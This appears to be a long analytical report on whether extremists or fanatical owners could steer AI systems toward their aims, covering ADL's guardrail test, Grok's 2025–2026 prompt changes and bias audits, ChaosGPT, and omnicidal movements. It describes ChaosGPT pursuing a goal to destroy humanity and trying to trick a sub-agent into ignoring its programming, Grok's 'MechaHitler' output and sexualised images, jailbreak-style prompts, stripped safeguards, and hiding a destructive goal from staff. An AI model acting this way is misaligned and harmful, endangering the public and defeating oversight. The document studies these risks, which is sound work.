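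The most recent case is the least certain. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) describes an early-stage project to build a chatbot that promotes Nazism, along with a game, a possible cryptocurrency to fund the project, and recruitment aimed at the United States, Germany and Argentina. All of this comes from one LinkedIn post by Sarah Womer, an open-source intelligence analyst. The journal's summary includes one screenshot of an X account purportedly running on "FuehrerAI", but doesn't name the underlying model or give figures for money or users. Small Wars Journal compares the project's structure to the Islamic State's digital operations, but one post is weak evidence for that comparison. FuehrerLLM might be a serious attempt, an existing model that one person has given a prompt and a logo, or a cryptocurrency scam aimed at Nazis.

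The cryptocurrency does at least address the risk that payment firms and app stores will cut off an extremist business. Gab depends on Apple to sell its subscriptions.

### The Anti-Defamation League's test

In December 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a test of how far open models would go without any alteration. For ADL's *The Safety Divide*, researchers put ten prompts to 17 models, ten times each, which gave 1,700 responses. They combined three rates into a "guardrail score":

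score = a × R + b × (1 − E) + (1 − a − b) × (1 − H)

R is the share of responses that were refusals, E is the share that got around the safety rules with a phrase such as "for educational purposes only", and H is the share with harmful content. The weights a and b varied with how dangerous the prompt was. ADL also tested two closed models for comparison.

| Model | Access | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
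| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | open | 99 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | closed | 94 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | open | 84 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | closed | 75 |
| Gemma-3 (Google) | open | 57 |

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score under this formula. The model gpt-oss-20b refused nearly everything, and ADL left it out of most of its results. GPT-5 scored worse than the older GPT-4o partly because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused.

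The models produced harmful content in 68% of responses about untraceable guns and silencers and in 44% of responses to a request for a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops, though nearly all the addresses Gemma-3 gave were wrong. They produced harmful content in 14% of responses to a request to argue that the Holocaust did not happen. No model ever refused a prompt built around an old antisemitic conspiracy theory.

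ADL calls the study exploratory, and its method is crude. Software searched the responses for words such as "weapon" and "racist", so an answer that condemned a racist question could count as harmful unless a human reviewer caught the error. JTA's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) pointed out that the prompts were elaborate. One presented an antisemitic question as the only way to save the user's injured grandmother. This is a fair objection to ADL's use of the word "easily", but it doesn't ease concerns about extremists, who can copy a prompt from a forum.

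The test is limited in a more basic way as evidence about doctrinal chatbots, because ADL counted single bad answers and reported no fine-tuning. Gab wants an assistant that gives the approved view every time. Given the 14% rate for Holocaust denial, an unaltered open model probably wouldn't give a group's view consistently. The group would probably still need a system prompt, fine-tuning or a model with its safeguards removed.

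### Does the doctrine affect what an agent does?

Middlebury and the ADL both tested the text that models produce, and Arya mostly answers questions. Neither result shows whether a model that states a doctrine would also act on it when working as an agent.

Arya's reported instructions could also change how an agent acts, because an agent acts by producing text that other software turns into commands. An agent running on those instructions would probably choose different sources for a school history lesson than an unmodified one, and might sort job applications differently. On a task unrelated to the doctrine, such as repairing a database, the instructions offer no guidance, and the agent's behaviour would presumably come from its original training.

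Arya's reported instructions consist of beliefs and rules about vocabulary, and none of them sets a goal. An agent instructed that climate change is a scam could work for a month without ever acting on that claim. Someone who wanted the system to pursue the movement's aims would have to state those aims, break them into tasks and check that the agent kept to them over hundreds of steps. Over those steps, the original prompt would become a smaller and smaller part of the text the model works from. Fine-tuning might hold up better over such a long task, but the usual material for it, manifestos and forum posts, contains few examples of anyone patiently carrying out a plan.

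A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give the same tasks to two copies of an agent, one with the doctrine and one without, and count the decisions that differ. The task descriptions would not mention the doctrine. The result would already matter to Gab's customers, since one reviewer of its app lists "custom agents" and repeatable tasks among the features.

For now, a chatbot's doctrine is more likely to lead to action through a person who believes it. In 2023 a British court sentenced a man to nine years in prison for entering the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, after a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend had encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. Extremists had not designed that chatbot, but Torba seems to see the opportunity to influence people this way. Combat Antisemitism Movement reports that he wrote in 2025 that most people trust any answer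 an AI model gives them.

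## How far Grok's owner could change its views

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is a commercial AI developer and not an extremist group. It is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and competes for customers with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Musk also has strong political opinions, which he posts on X, the social network he owns. He has spent more than $445 million supporting Republican candidates, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Many American voters share his opinions, so a Grok that repeated all of them would still not be goal-divergent AI.

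Gab could write instructions for a model but could hardly afford to train a good one. xAI, by contrast, was not limited by money or talent. It runs the world's largest AI supercomputer, according to Rumage's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. Something else must have kept Musk from getting the model he wanted, and it might also hinder a fanatic who owned such a company.

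Rumage writes that xAI set out to make generative AI less "woke". Officially, the company wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". In 2026 a spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". Musk apparently thinks rival models lean left and repeat the errors of the press. From his point of view, moving Grok to the right makes it more neutral.

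### The prompt changes of 2025

In February 2025, X users found that a change to Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

In the next incident, early on 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had earlier accused its leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to SpaceDaily. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI announced the next day that somebody had made an "unauthorized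 modification" to the prompt and circumvented the company's review process. xAI reversed the change, promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and began publishing its prompts. It did not say who was responsible or release the altered prompt, and nothing public shows that Musk ordered the change.

Musk was open about wanting other changes. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Its answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*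 (2025).

Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI added an instruction over the 4 July weekend for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction that day.

xAI's apology gave a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had brought back a set of old instructions, according to the statement quoted by The Post Millennial. These led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones, and xAI said the underlying model was not at fault, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The timing fits this account, because the "politically incorrect" line had been in place for a day or more before the update. xAI also restored that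 line on 15 July, so it evidently did not regard the line as the main problem. The two instructions may still have made each other worse.

That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI told the model to answer from its own analysis and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". In this case the company used the prompt to reduce its owner's influence.

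The largest scandal since then involved safeguards more than ideology. Around the turn of 2026, Grok complied with requests to undress people in photographs, some of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported an estimate that it had posted millions of sexualised images on X within days. According to Masnick and Bode, Musk helped promote the trend by replying "perfect" to a picture of himself in a bikini. He later warned that users who made illegal images would face consequences.

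### Measuring the tilt

The best before-and-after test comes from The New York Times. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's programming interface. They repeated the questions with different system prompts that xAI had used on X, which largely isolates the effect of the prompt. Grok's answer on the number of genders was "potentially infinite" on 8 July and two by 11 July.

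By then more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Nobody at xAI seems to have wanted that. The version sold to businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

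Other researchers gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. One of the researchers writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the raters placed Grok furthest to the left of the major models released by late summer 2025. This doesn't contradict the Times, because a model can move right and still be on the left. The version on X may also have differed from the one the raters judged.

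The Washington Post got a similarly mixed result in June 2026. Of six chatbots, Grok 4.3 gave the most right-leaning answers, but it still gave purely left-leaning ones more often, according to The Decoder. The Post also tested Gab's Arya, which made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Torba had advertised Arya a year earlier as the only reliably right-wing model. His instructions seem to have had less effect than he claimed, at least on these questions.

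A single left-right score can hide how a model treats different users. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, in which simulated users revealed a randomly assigned political identity and then asked for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok declined to take a position 85% of the time. When it did take one, its answers averaged about 4 for strong liberals and almost 0 for strong conservatives, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The older Grok 3 had adapted its answers to both sides, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives, yet the average position barely moved between versions. Timoneda could not tell whether training or instructions had caused the change.

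The most lopsided result came just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Researchers from Convovo and Cornell University asked two models, through their programming interfaces, to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. They then repeated the question for 30 of the races without web search.

| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| With web search, nearly 500 races | Republican in 92% of answers | Democrat in 97% of answers |
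| Without web search, 30 races | Refused 27, Democrat 3 | Democrat 24, Republican 1, refused 5 |

Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared when it could not search. With search, it cited a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Cornell professor Tapan Parikh concluded that GPT's choice comes mostly from its weights, whereas Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it uses. The researchers also found about 1,240 hidden tokens attached to a request to Grok, which may be instructions from xAI, but their content is unknown. The consumer apps refused the same questions until Parikh got round their safeguards, so most users would not have received these recommendations.

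A year earlier, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) had asked Grok how to vote on a California redistricting measure, and Grok gave the answer Democrats preferred. One anecdote can't establish a trend, but this one is consistent with xAI having since changed something.

Not every test finds Grok more partisan than its rivals. Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, ran a benchmark of whether models stayed neutral while a simulated user argued with them. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the long simulated conversations, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 57%. Staying neutral in an argument is a different task from picking a candidate, however.

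Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model has written since October 2025, gives an owner another way to spread his views. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using software to estimate whether the author of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's author appeared more conservative than Wikipedia's in nine out of ten Republican biographies, but in only about half the Democratic ones. The apparent slant also became more conservative as politicians' voting records did, about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, so Grokipedia also made the most liberal politicians sound more liberal.

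To check for personal favouritism, Koch and Posztos then compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similar races where it had not. The two groups' biographies had shifted by nearly the same amount (0.172 and 0.156), a difference well within the margin of error. However, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) found that Grokipedia is kinder than Wikipedia to most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and less so to social liberals. Grokipedia may therefore reflect Musk's general outlook without favouring his preferred candidates.

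### What resisted him, and whether it would resist a fanatic

**Training data.** In a July 2025 post quoted by Maginative, Musk blamed the internet for Grok's views, complaining that it holds a vast mountain of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense. The Decoder says xAI probably trained Grok on the same text as other chatbots, or even on their output. Writing enough new text to outweigh the existing text would be slow. Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, had about 885,000 articles at its launch. Even at 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 4.4 billion tokens, or 0.15% of Dolma, a public collection of training text.

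A fanatical owner would face this obstacle too, and his views would probably be rarer in the data than Musk's. But he could filter the data harshly, generate far more text by machine and accept a worse model. He could also fine-tune the model on his own material. Musk has a similar idea for Grok. In August 2026 he told SpaceX employees that he would train it on their work and called them its "parents", according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026).

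When xAI tried to make Grok less deferential to the press, the chatbot praised Hitler for some hours. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, was not surprised. He said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models don't precisely understand their system prompts and only predict the next word. An instruction to be "politically incorrect" makes many kinds of text more likely, including many that its author didn't intend.

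A neo-Nazi owner might have welcomed that result. But the problem gets worse as the owner's aims become more specific. For example, a sect that expects only a chosen few to survive could hardly explain in a short instruction who they are.

Some of the answers Musk disliked were well supported, so changing them made Grok less reliable. That harms a company that advertises truth, though perhaps only slightly. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company Forum AI tested four leading chatbots, including Grok, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. All four remained on sale. A fanatic would care even less about errors that supported his doctrine. He would need accuracy only on subjects his plans depended on, such as chemistry, and a model may be accurate on those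 even if it is wrong about the Holocaust.

**Customers.** The clearest sign of commercial pressure is that xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without its political instructions. Musk also has trouble competing on quality. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, he reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" (Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Musk reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat to say that this was because the company couldn't compete (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*).

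In October, Musk announced that a product called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 alongside other companies' models, choosing whichever was likely to give the best outcome (Constantin 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Claude's answers reflect Anthropic's training, so Musk gave up some control over the product's answers to improve it. Gab did much the same when it began selling access to ChatGPT and Claude.

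An owner who didn't need customers would escape this pressure but lose the revenue they bring. Only a very rich individual or a state could afford to run a frontier company without regard to sales.

There is little evidence that employees held Musk back. xAI blamed individual employees for the February and May changes, which suggests that staff with access could bypass the company's controls. New Mexico alleges that managers ignored staff warnings about sexualised images, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). An engineer who will add a line about media bias might still refuse to work on a system meant to kill people, or might report it. Such resistance would restrain a fanatic more than staff restrained Musk, unless the fanatic hired believers or hid the project's purpose.

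Governments have mostly acted against Grok's images, not its opinions. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* (Puri, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and related companies in November 2026. New Mexico's suit followed within days, almost a year after the scandal. In July the US Federal Trade Commission warned about companies that distort AI output for ideological reasons, but it mentioned xAI only in a footnote about advertising, according to The New Republic.

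Some federal actions even favour Musk. A presidential order restricts government purchases to ideologically neutral models, and the examples of bias that Brookings quotes from it are mostly ideas associated with the left, such as systemic racism. In June 2026 the Justice Department sided with xAI in a lawsuit over pollution from a data centre, partly because the company's AI supports military operations, according to Bode and Masnick. A fanatical owner could get similar protection if he made his company useful to an army and kept his aims quiet, but he would presumably lose it at once if he announced that he wanted to destroy humanity.

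### How deep the changes went

The argument that an owner has great power over a model's views rests on how quickly Grok's answers have changed. A line of text altered its answers on government and economics within days, and in May 2025 a single unauthorised change altered its answers overnight. Neither change required a new training run. A rich owner can evidently make a frontier model express many of his opinions almost as soon as he decides to.

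However, the changes proved hard to control, and xAI often withdrew them. Later adjustments brought Grok back towards neutrality, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*. Nearly a year after the July changes, Grok still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones in the Post's test. Without web search, Grok 4.7 mostly declined to choose a candidate.

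The argument from speed seems stronger if an owner only wants to influence readers, who see a model's answers and not its weights. The October result also suggests that the 2025 retreat was not permanent. But a fanatic who wanted a system to pursue his aims unsupervised would need a change that lasted across tasks, and Musk's record shows little evidence of one, even for ordinary conservative opinions. He may never have seriously tried, since a thoroughly partisan model would be harder to sell.

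Musk's changes were also unusually visible, because millions of people use Grok in public. Outsiders can even detect a change to a prompt they cannot read. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, put the same open-ended questions to a model at two different times and turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They averaged each batch of lists (μ₁ and μ₂) and measured how similar the averages were:

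s = cos(μ₁, μ₂)

They then shuffled the answers between the batches many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a similarity as low as s, they concluded that the prompt had changed. With Grok 4's published prompt and a version edited to favour conservative Christianity, the test gave the right answer in all 50 comparisons, 13 of which involved no change. The other 37 all used the same edit, so the result is little evidence that the test would catch subtler ones. The method can also react to a harmless spelling mistake in a prompt. It also requires access to the model, which a fanatical owner with no customers would have no reason to give outsiders.

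## ChaosGPT and people who want humanity to end

The changes to Grok affected the opinions it expressed. In April 2023, an anonymous user with far fewer resources than Grok's developer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. The agent was weak, and the user may well have been joking. Some people do seriously want to destroy humanity, but they seem to be few and mostly alone.

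### What ChaosGPT did

ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that turns a language model into an agent. Auto-GPT asks the model for a plan, carries out a step, gives the model the result and asks what to do next. Auto-GPT's developers had business ideas in mind, but according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the ChaosGPT user described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its goals were to destroy humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. The first two goals conflict, because destroying humanity would leave no one to rule. The user accessed the underlying model, GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's standard API.

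ChaosGPT could search the web, save files, run code and start other agents, and the user set it to run until it had finished. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes a video of the run. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then turned to Twitter to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second agent to research them, but that agent replied that it was concerned only with peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to Google. When Vice published its article, the campaign had produced only two tweets, from an account with 19 followers.

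Both agents ran on GPT-3.5. The user's prompt alone gave one a destructive goal, but the other still refused, apparently because of OpenAI's training.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributes ChaosGPT's failure to a lack of intelligence and resources. Agents at that time planned badly over long periods and repeated their mistakes. ChaosGPT also had no money, laboratory or accomplices, so even a much cleverer agent in its position would have started slowly.

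Agents have become far more capable since then, and Britain's AI Security Institute now tests them on long simulated cyberattacks. A user could also run the agent and all its helpers on a downloaded model that somebody has modified so that it doesn't refuse requests.

A simulated cyberattack has a definite end, though, and the agent quickly gets feedback on whether each step worked. Destroying humanity would take many steps in the physical world, with little such feedback. A modern ChaosGPT would probably be much better at ordinary crime, such as breaking into computers or stealing money, than at the goal in its prompt.

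### Who would press the button

The philosopher Émile Torres has tried to work out who would want to destroy the world. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) complained that scholars had studied dangerous technologies in detail but almost ignored the people who might use them. Torres imagined that everyone on Earth had a "doomsday button" and asked who would press it. Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else's. This rules out most states and political terrorists. For example, Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that annihilating humanity would not have helped the Irish Republican Army win Northern Ireland.

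Torres sorts the remaining dangers into five types. Some of them threaten a permanent collapse of civilisation more than extinction.

| Type | One of Torres's examples | What the example wants or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | A hypothetical machine that makes paperclips | Raw materials, including the atoms in human bodies |
| Idiosyncratic actors | The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 | A massacre as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing |
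| Ecoterrorists | James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel in 2010 | An end to human births |
| Religious terrorists | Aum Shinrikyo | A world war that its members would survive |
| Rogue states | North Korea | Power over territory |

Torres thinks the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed the button, and Lee probably would have pressed one that sterilised everybody. These are guesses about dead people. The test also probably overstates how many people would be dangerous, because pressing a button takes only a moment's willingness, while building a weapon or an AI system takes years of work.

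Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. Members of Heaven's Gate, an American sect, killed themselves in 1997 because they expected to board an alien spacecraft, but they did not try to kill anyone else. The Islamic State is harder to classify. *Agential Risks* lists it among movements that have advocated something like omnicide, but four months later Torres argued that world-destroying weapons would wreck its plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. The later view better fits an organisation that taxed eight million people and ran gas plants.

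Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates motives from aims. People with similar motives can have different aims, such as killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war or causing human extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the letter bomber, wanted industrial civilisation to collapse so that people would return to a wilder life. The Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist group, called humanity a virus and wanted it to go extinct.

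The distinction affects what kind of AI system someone would need to build. Kaczynski's aim would require one that wrecked industry and then left the survivors alone, while a system that never stopped would be acceptable only to someone who wanted extinction.

### The Palm Springs bombing

Some people want extinction out of a kind of compassion. Negative utilitarians hold that morality is about reducing suffering, and the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly. Efilists, who take their name from "life" spelled backwards, hold a version of this idea and regard the end of all conscious life as morally desirable. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, writes that the movement appeared in the late 2000s, has stayed almost entirely online and centres on a few influencers. Nobody had linked it to terrorism before 2025.

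On 17 May that year, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring four people and destroying much of the building. He tried and failed to livestream the attack. In a half-hour recording, he spoke of sterilising the planet of the disease of life. He had picked the clinic as a symbol of reproduction and said he wanted to get people's attention.

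Researchers disagree about what to call Bartkus's beliefs. Pozzoli describes him as an efilist and says that pro-mortalists, who think it better not to exist, oppose harming others. Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, treats pro-mortalism as the more extreme creed, whose followers want to hasten death, with or without the victim's consent. Bartkus used both words. Efilism and pro-mortalism both grew out of anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong, whose best-known defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar. He argues against creating people because those who never exist are spared pain and miss no pleasure. This argument does not justify killing people who already exist.

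According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus used it in January 2025 to research how to make powerful explosions. Three days later an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, came to stay for two weeks, and the two men ran experiments in a garage. Prosecutors said that Park sent or paid for about 270 pounds of a chemical used in explosives.

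The Justice Department does not say what the chatbot answered or whether the answers helped. Scripps News' *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies* (2025) reports that the two men met on fringe online forums and that Park died in custody within weeks of his arrest. The allegations against him therefore never went to trial. The bomber wanted all life to end and apparently had an accomplice, a chatbot and months to prepare, but he killed only himself.

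### How many such people there are

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses "the apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He counts an event as devastating civilisation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade, a lower threshold than extinction. He reasons that people vary so much that almost any action, however self-defeating, would be chosen by some small fraction of them. People in the apocalyptic residual may act out of hatred, revenge or delusion, or because they want to see what happens.

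The danger then depends on how many people have the means. If N people could each do it alone, and each has an independent chance p of choosing to, the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Torres uses the same arithmetic for accidents. If 500 people had doomsday buttons and each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing theirs by mistake, disaster within the decade would be about 99% likely. Nobody knows p for deliberate destruction, so the table's value of one in a million is only an illustration.

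| People able to act alone | Expected number willing | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% |

The fraction could be much lower among people with rare technical skills, who often have careers and colleagues to lose. It could also be higher, since Aum had no trouble recruiting science graduates.

The apocalyptic residual is unlikely to stay the same size. The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule creates much of it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade. A novel is poor evidence about how people become radicals, but the general point is reasonable, because policy can make this group larger or smaller.

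Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to produce more apocalyptic movements, and cites a 2010 poll in which 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. But expecting the end of the world is very different from trying to bring it about, and presumably almost none of those people tried.

Police figures also don't establish how many people want humanity to end. Baumgartner reports that the FBI was investigating more than 250 cases linked to 764, an online network that exploits children and that court documents describe as seeking to destroy civilised society. One offshoot, No Lives Matter, wants total annihilation. But a child abuse case reveals little about whether the suspect wants humanity to end. The Combating Terrorism Center finds that ideology plays a secondary part in this kind of violence, which grows out of online subcultures that reward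 shocking behaviour. These subcultures can encourage a lone attacker, but they seem poorly suited to a project that needs years of patient cooperation.

### The case that terrorists will not destroy humanity

The most careful sceptical argument comes from two terrorism researchers, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Among eight billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity.
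2. One person can hardly do it alone, so several people would have to act together.
3. In most cases all of them would have to share the aim, and few ideologies can persuade a group to adopt it.
4. A direct attack would take scientific skill and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, or even one with a state behind it.
5. Easier methods exist, but they would end humanity only in rare circumstances.

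They conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term, though it is possible in theory.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think three kinds of ideology could unite a group that wants to end humanity. The first is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. The second is a form of environmentalism that seeks to save nature from people. One group, RISE, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it needed the planet to remain habitable. The third is negative utilitarianism, which Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any violent group or individual openly adopt. Bartkus came close to doing so two years later, but his case otherwise fits their argument, since he apparently had one accomplice rather than an organisation.

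The easier methods include sabotaging a defence against some other disaster. For example, a believer inside NASA could doom humanity by spoiling a mission to deflect an asteroid. This would take little skill but would work only if an asteroid were about to hit the Earth. Kallenborn and Ackerman also mention removing the safeguards from a superintelligent AI, one that surpasses people at every mental task. They suspect that many terrorist organisations, and even some individuals, could find the technical knowledge for this kind of sabotage. A group might therefore be able to damage the controls on someone else's AI even if it could never build one itself.

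They discuss building one only briefly and cautiously. They wrote in 2023 that the immediate risk was zero because no superintelligence existed, and that it would jump once somebody invented one. The size of the increase depends on what the system requires. If it needs a huge data centre, terrorists will struggle to get one, but if a laptop and an internet connection are enough, many people could do it. Safety standards would do little good, because terrorists would ignore them.

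Torres challenges the claims about skill and numbers, arguing that dangerous technologies are becoming more powerful and easier to obtain. What once took a state may later take a small group and eventually one person, and then it would no longer matter that omnicidal people rarely find each other. Kallenborn and Ackerman accept much of this. They describe how better tools reduce the skill needed to engineer a microbe, and they say AI may lower the barriers considerably. They disagree with Torres more about how soon these changes will matter than about their direction.

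Bostrom describes an intermediate case in which five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a germ that kills billions. He doesn't say this is possible, but he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if it were. The need for a shared aim gives little protection when the team is that small, because five people who wanted everybody dead could probably find each other online.

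### Why isolation matters more for AI

Training a frontier model takes hundreds of people. If 10,000 people in the world have the relevant skills, and one in a million of them wants humanity to end, the expected number of willing specialists is 0.01. Even if the fraction were a thousand times higher, there would be only about ten, scattered among rival companies and with good reason to hide their views.

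A leader could get around this by deceiving the staff, as Aum hid its weapons from most of its members. But people who train a model have to keep examining what it does, so they would probably notice a destructive goal. The leader could instead have them build an ordinary assistant, then have two or three believers add the goal at the end by fine-tuning. The company would then look like any other start-up until a late stage, though it would still need a lot of money and a plausible business.

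Isolation is much less of an obstacle to someone who downloads a model. One YouTuber made GPT-4chan, and one anonymous user set up ChaosGPT. A lone misanthrope can already give a destructive goal to an agent about as good as the best free models he can afford to run, but he cannot easily give it to a better one.

### Whether agents could replace the missing people

AI agents might do the work of the colleagues he lacks. They don't have to share his beliefs, and agents that run on his own machines won't report him to the police. Leading laboratories already use AI for a growing share of their research, so training a good model will probably take fewer people. This is the most serious problem for the sceptical argument, which depends heavily on the difficulty of assembling a willing team.

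The best AI agents he could use for the research are commercial and might refuse to help him. If he used downloaded agents instead, he would be trying to catch up with companies that have better agents and far more chips. He would probably stay behind the leading companies as long as they keep improving, although a system well short of the frontier might one day be dangerous enough.

Paying for chips would also remain a problem, even with agents that write excellent code. The agents might earn or steal some of the money, but each large theft or purchase would give somebody a chance to notice.

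Physical work is harder to replace. Bartkus allegedly relied on another person for his chemicals. A capable AI agent could place orders and hire contractors who didn't know what the work was for, which would weaken the claim that everyone involved must share the aim. But suppliers, landlords and delivery drivers would still see parts of the project and might become suspicious.

Working alone with machines would also deprive him of criticism. Copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes, and a model he had altered to agree with him might be slow to point out that his plan was failing.

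Investigators would also lose the kind of evidence they got about Bartkus from the chat application's records, although the Justice Department's account mentions no warning before his attack.

Kallenborn and Ackerman mention the possibility of a radicalised computer scientist who already has access to the data centre. An employee of a frontier laboratory would avoid most of these difficulties, because the company has already raised the money, bought the chips and recruited a team. He would mainly have to hide what he was doing from his colleagues.

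## Way of the Future and ideological commitment inside the technology industry

Some people in the technology industry hold openly religious beliefs about AI. In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, then an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to promote a god based on AI. He had money, technical skill and contacts in the field, which a lone misanthrope usually lacks, but the church seems to have built nothing.

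### A church for an artificial god

Levandowski registered the church in California as a nonprofit religious corporation. Its mission was "to develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by worshipping it, according to Live Science's *Church that Worships AI God May Be the Way of the Future*. In 2017 he told *Wired* that he knew no better word than "god" for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He insisted the church was not a prank.

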